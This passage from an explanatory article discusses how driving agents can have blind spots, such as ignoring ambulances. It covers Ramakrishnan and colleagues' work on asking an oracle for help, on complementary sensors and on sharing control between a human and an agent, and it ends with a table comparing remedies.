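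Asking for help is therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for a request is below 0.092. Near the hospital, where 5 per cent of these vehicles are ambulances, asking is worthwhile at penalties up to 2.3, which is 25 times as high. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prefer asking for help to changing the policy because a new policy would have to treat both types of vehicle the same way, so it would be wrong beside one of them.

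The method would need changes for a deep network because two camera images are almost never identical. Each observation would have only one label, so there would be no conflicts to resolve. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar states first, but leave this and tests with real people to future work. The classifier's input would then matter. It could learn only that big white vehicles are risky if it received the agent's merged features, but it could learn to recognise ambulances from camera images that show the markings. The labels would train it to give those few pixels more weight, a training signal that an ordinary novelty detector lacks.

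### Help from different sensors

The oracle can also be a machine whose sensors complement the agent's. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lidar detects shape but not colour, while a camera detects colour but doesn't measure shape directly. A microphone that picks up a siren could help the driving agent tell an ambulance from a white car, even when the two look the same on camera.

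People have blind spots too, and the 2019 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues drops the assumption of a perfect oracle. In its highway task, the agent learned to drive among cars and trucks in a simulator without ambulances. The human knew about ambulances but drove badly near trucks. The real road had both trucks and ambulances, so neither the agent nor the human could drive safely alone.

This agent's sensors detected ambulances, but its policy ignored them because they had never mattered in training. The method therefore first had to identify which ignored inputs were important. It learned to predict the human's actions from recorded demonstrations, and it counted an input as missing from the agent's policy if the input helped with the prediction and wasn't redundant with those the agent already used. This step kept the ambulances and removed the red trees.

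When the agent and the human disagreed, the method then decided which was at fault. If one of the missing inputs was active, such as an ambulance nearby, it marked the situation as a blind spot of the agent. Otherwise, it attributed the disagreement to human error. To find the human's blind spots, it predicted what the human would do in the simulator and used the agent's value estimates to identify serious mistakes. Two classifiers then estimated the probability of a blind spot for the agent and for the human, and whichever of the agent and the human had the lower probability took control.

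In both the highway task and a new version of Catcher, this arrangement did almost as well as the best way of sharing control between the two. It also handled random human errors better than either driver alone, because it left the agent in control wherever the agent was reliable. *Learning to Complement Humans* likewise found that teams of people and machines outperformed either alone in scientific discovery and medical diagnosis.

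The method assumes that the human and the agent never share a blind spot. If α_a, α_h and α_n are the shares of real situations in which only the agent fails, only the human fails, and neither fails, it sets

α_a + α_h + α_n = 1.

This doesn't allow for situations in which the driver and the agent both fail. If an ambulance approaches from behind a truck with its siren off, both may miss it, and then handing over control doesn't help.

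### What each remedy adds and leaves out

| Remedy | Information added | What it needs | Loss it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-preserving encoder | Differences in the input that ordinary training would discard | A constrained network, trained from the start | Anything the sensors don't record; small details stay under-weighted |
| Reconstruction or prediction objective | Details that help to rebuild the input or predict what comes next | An extra training task and varied data | Anything the sensors don't record, and details too rare in training to affect the objective |
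| Detector with its own encoder | Details that the agent's encoder dropped | A second network with access to the raw input | Anything the sensors don't record; the agent's own aliasing; possible under-weighting |
| Several hypotheses | Other goals or rules that fit the training data | Observations from the new setting, and usually a few labels | Differences that don't appear in those observations |
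| Oracle labels | Which observations are dangerous | Many labels from someone who knows the true state, and help on request | Complete aliasing, where it can flag the whole class but not the dangerous member |
| A person or machine with different sensors | Facts that the agent's sensors don't record | A second observer and a rule for handing over control | Dangers that both observers miss |
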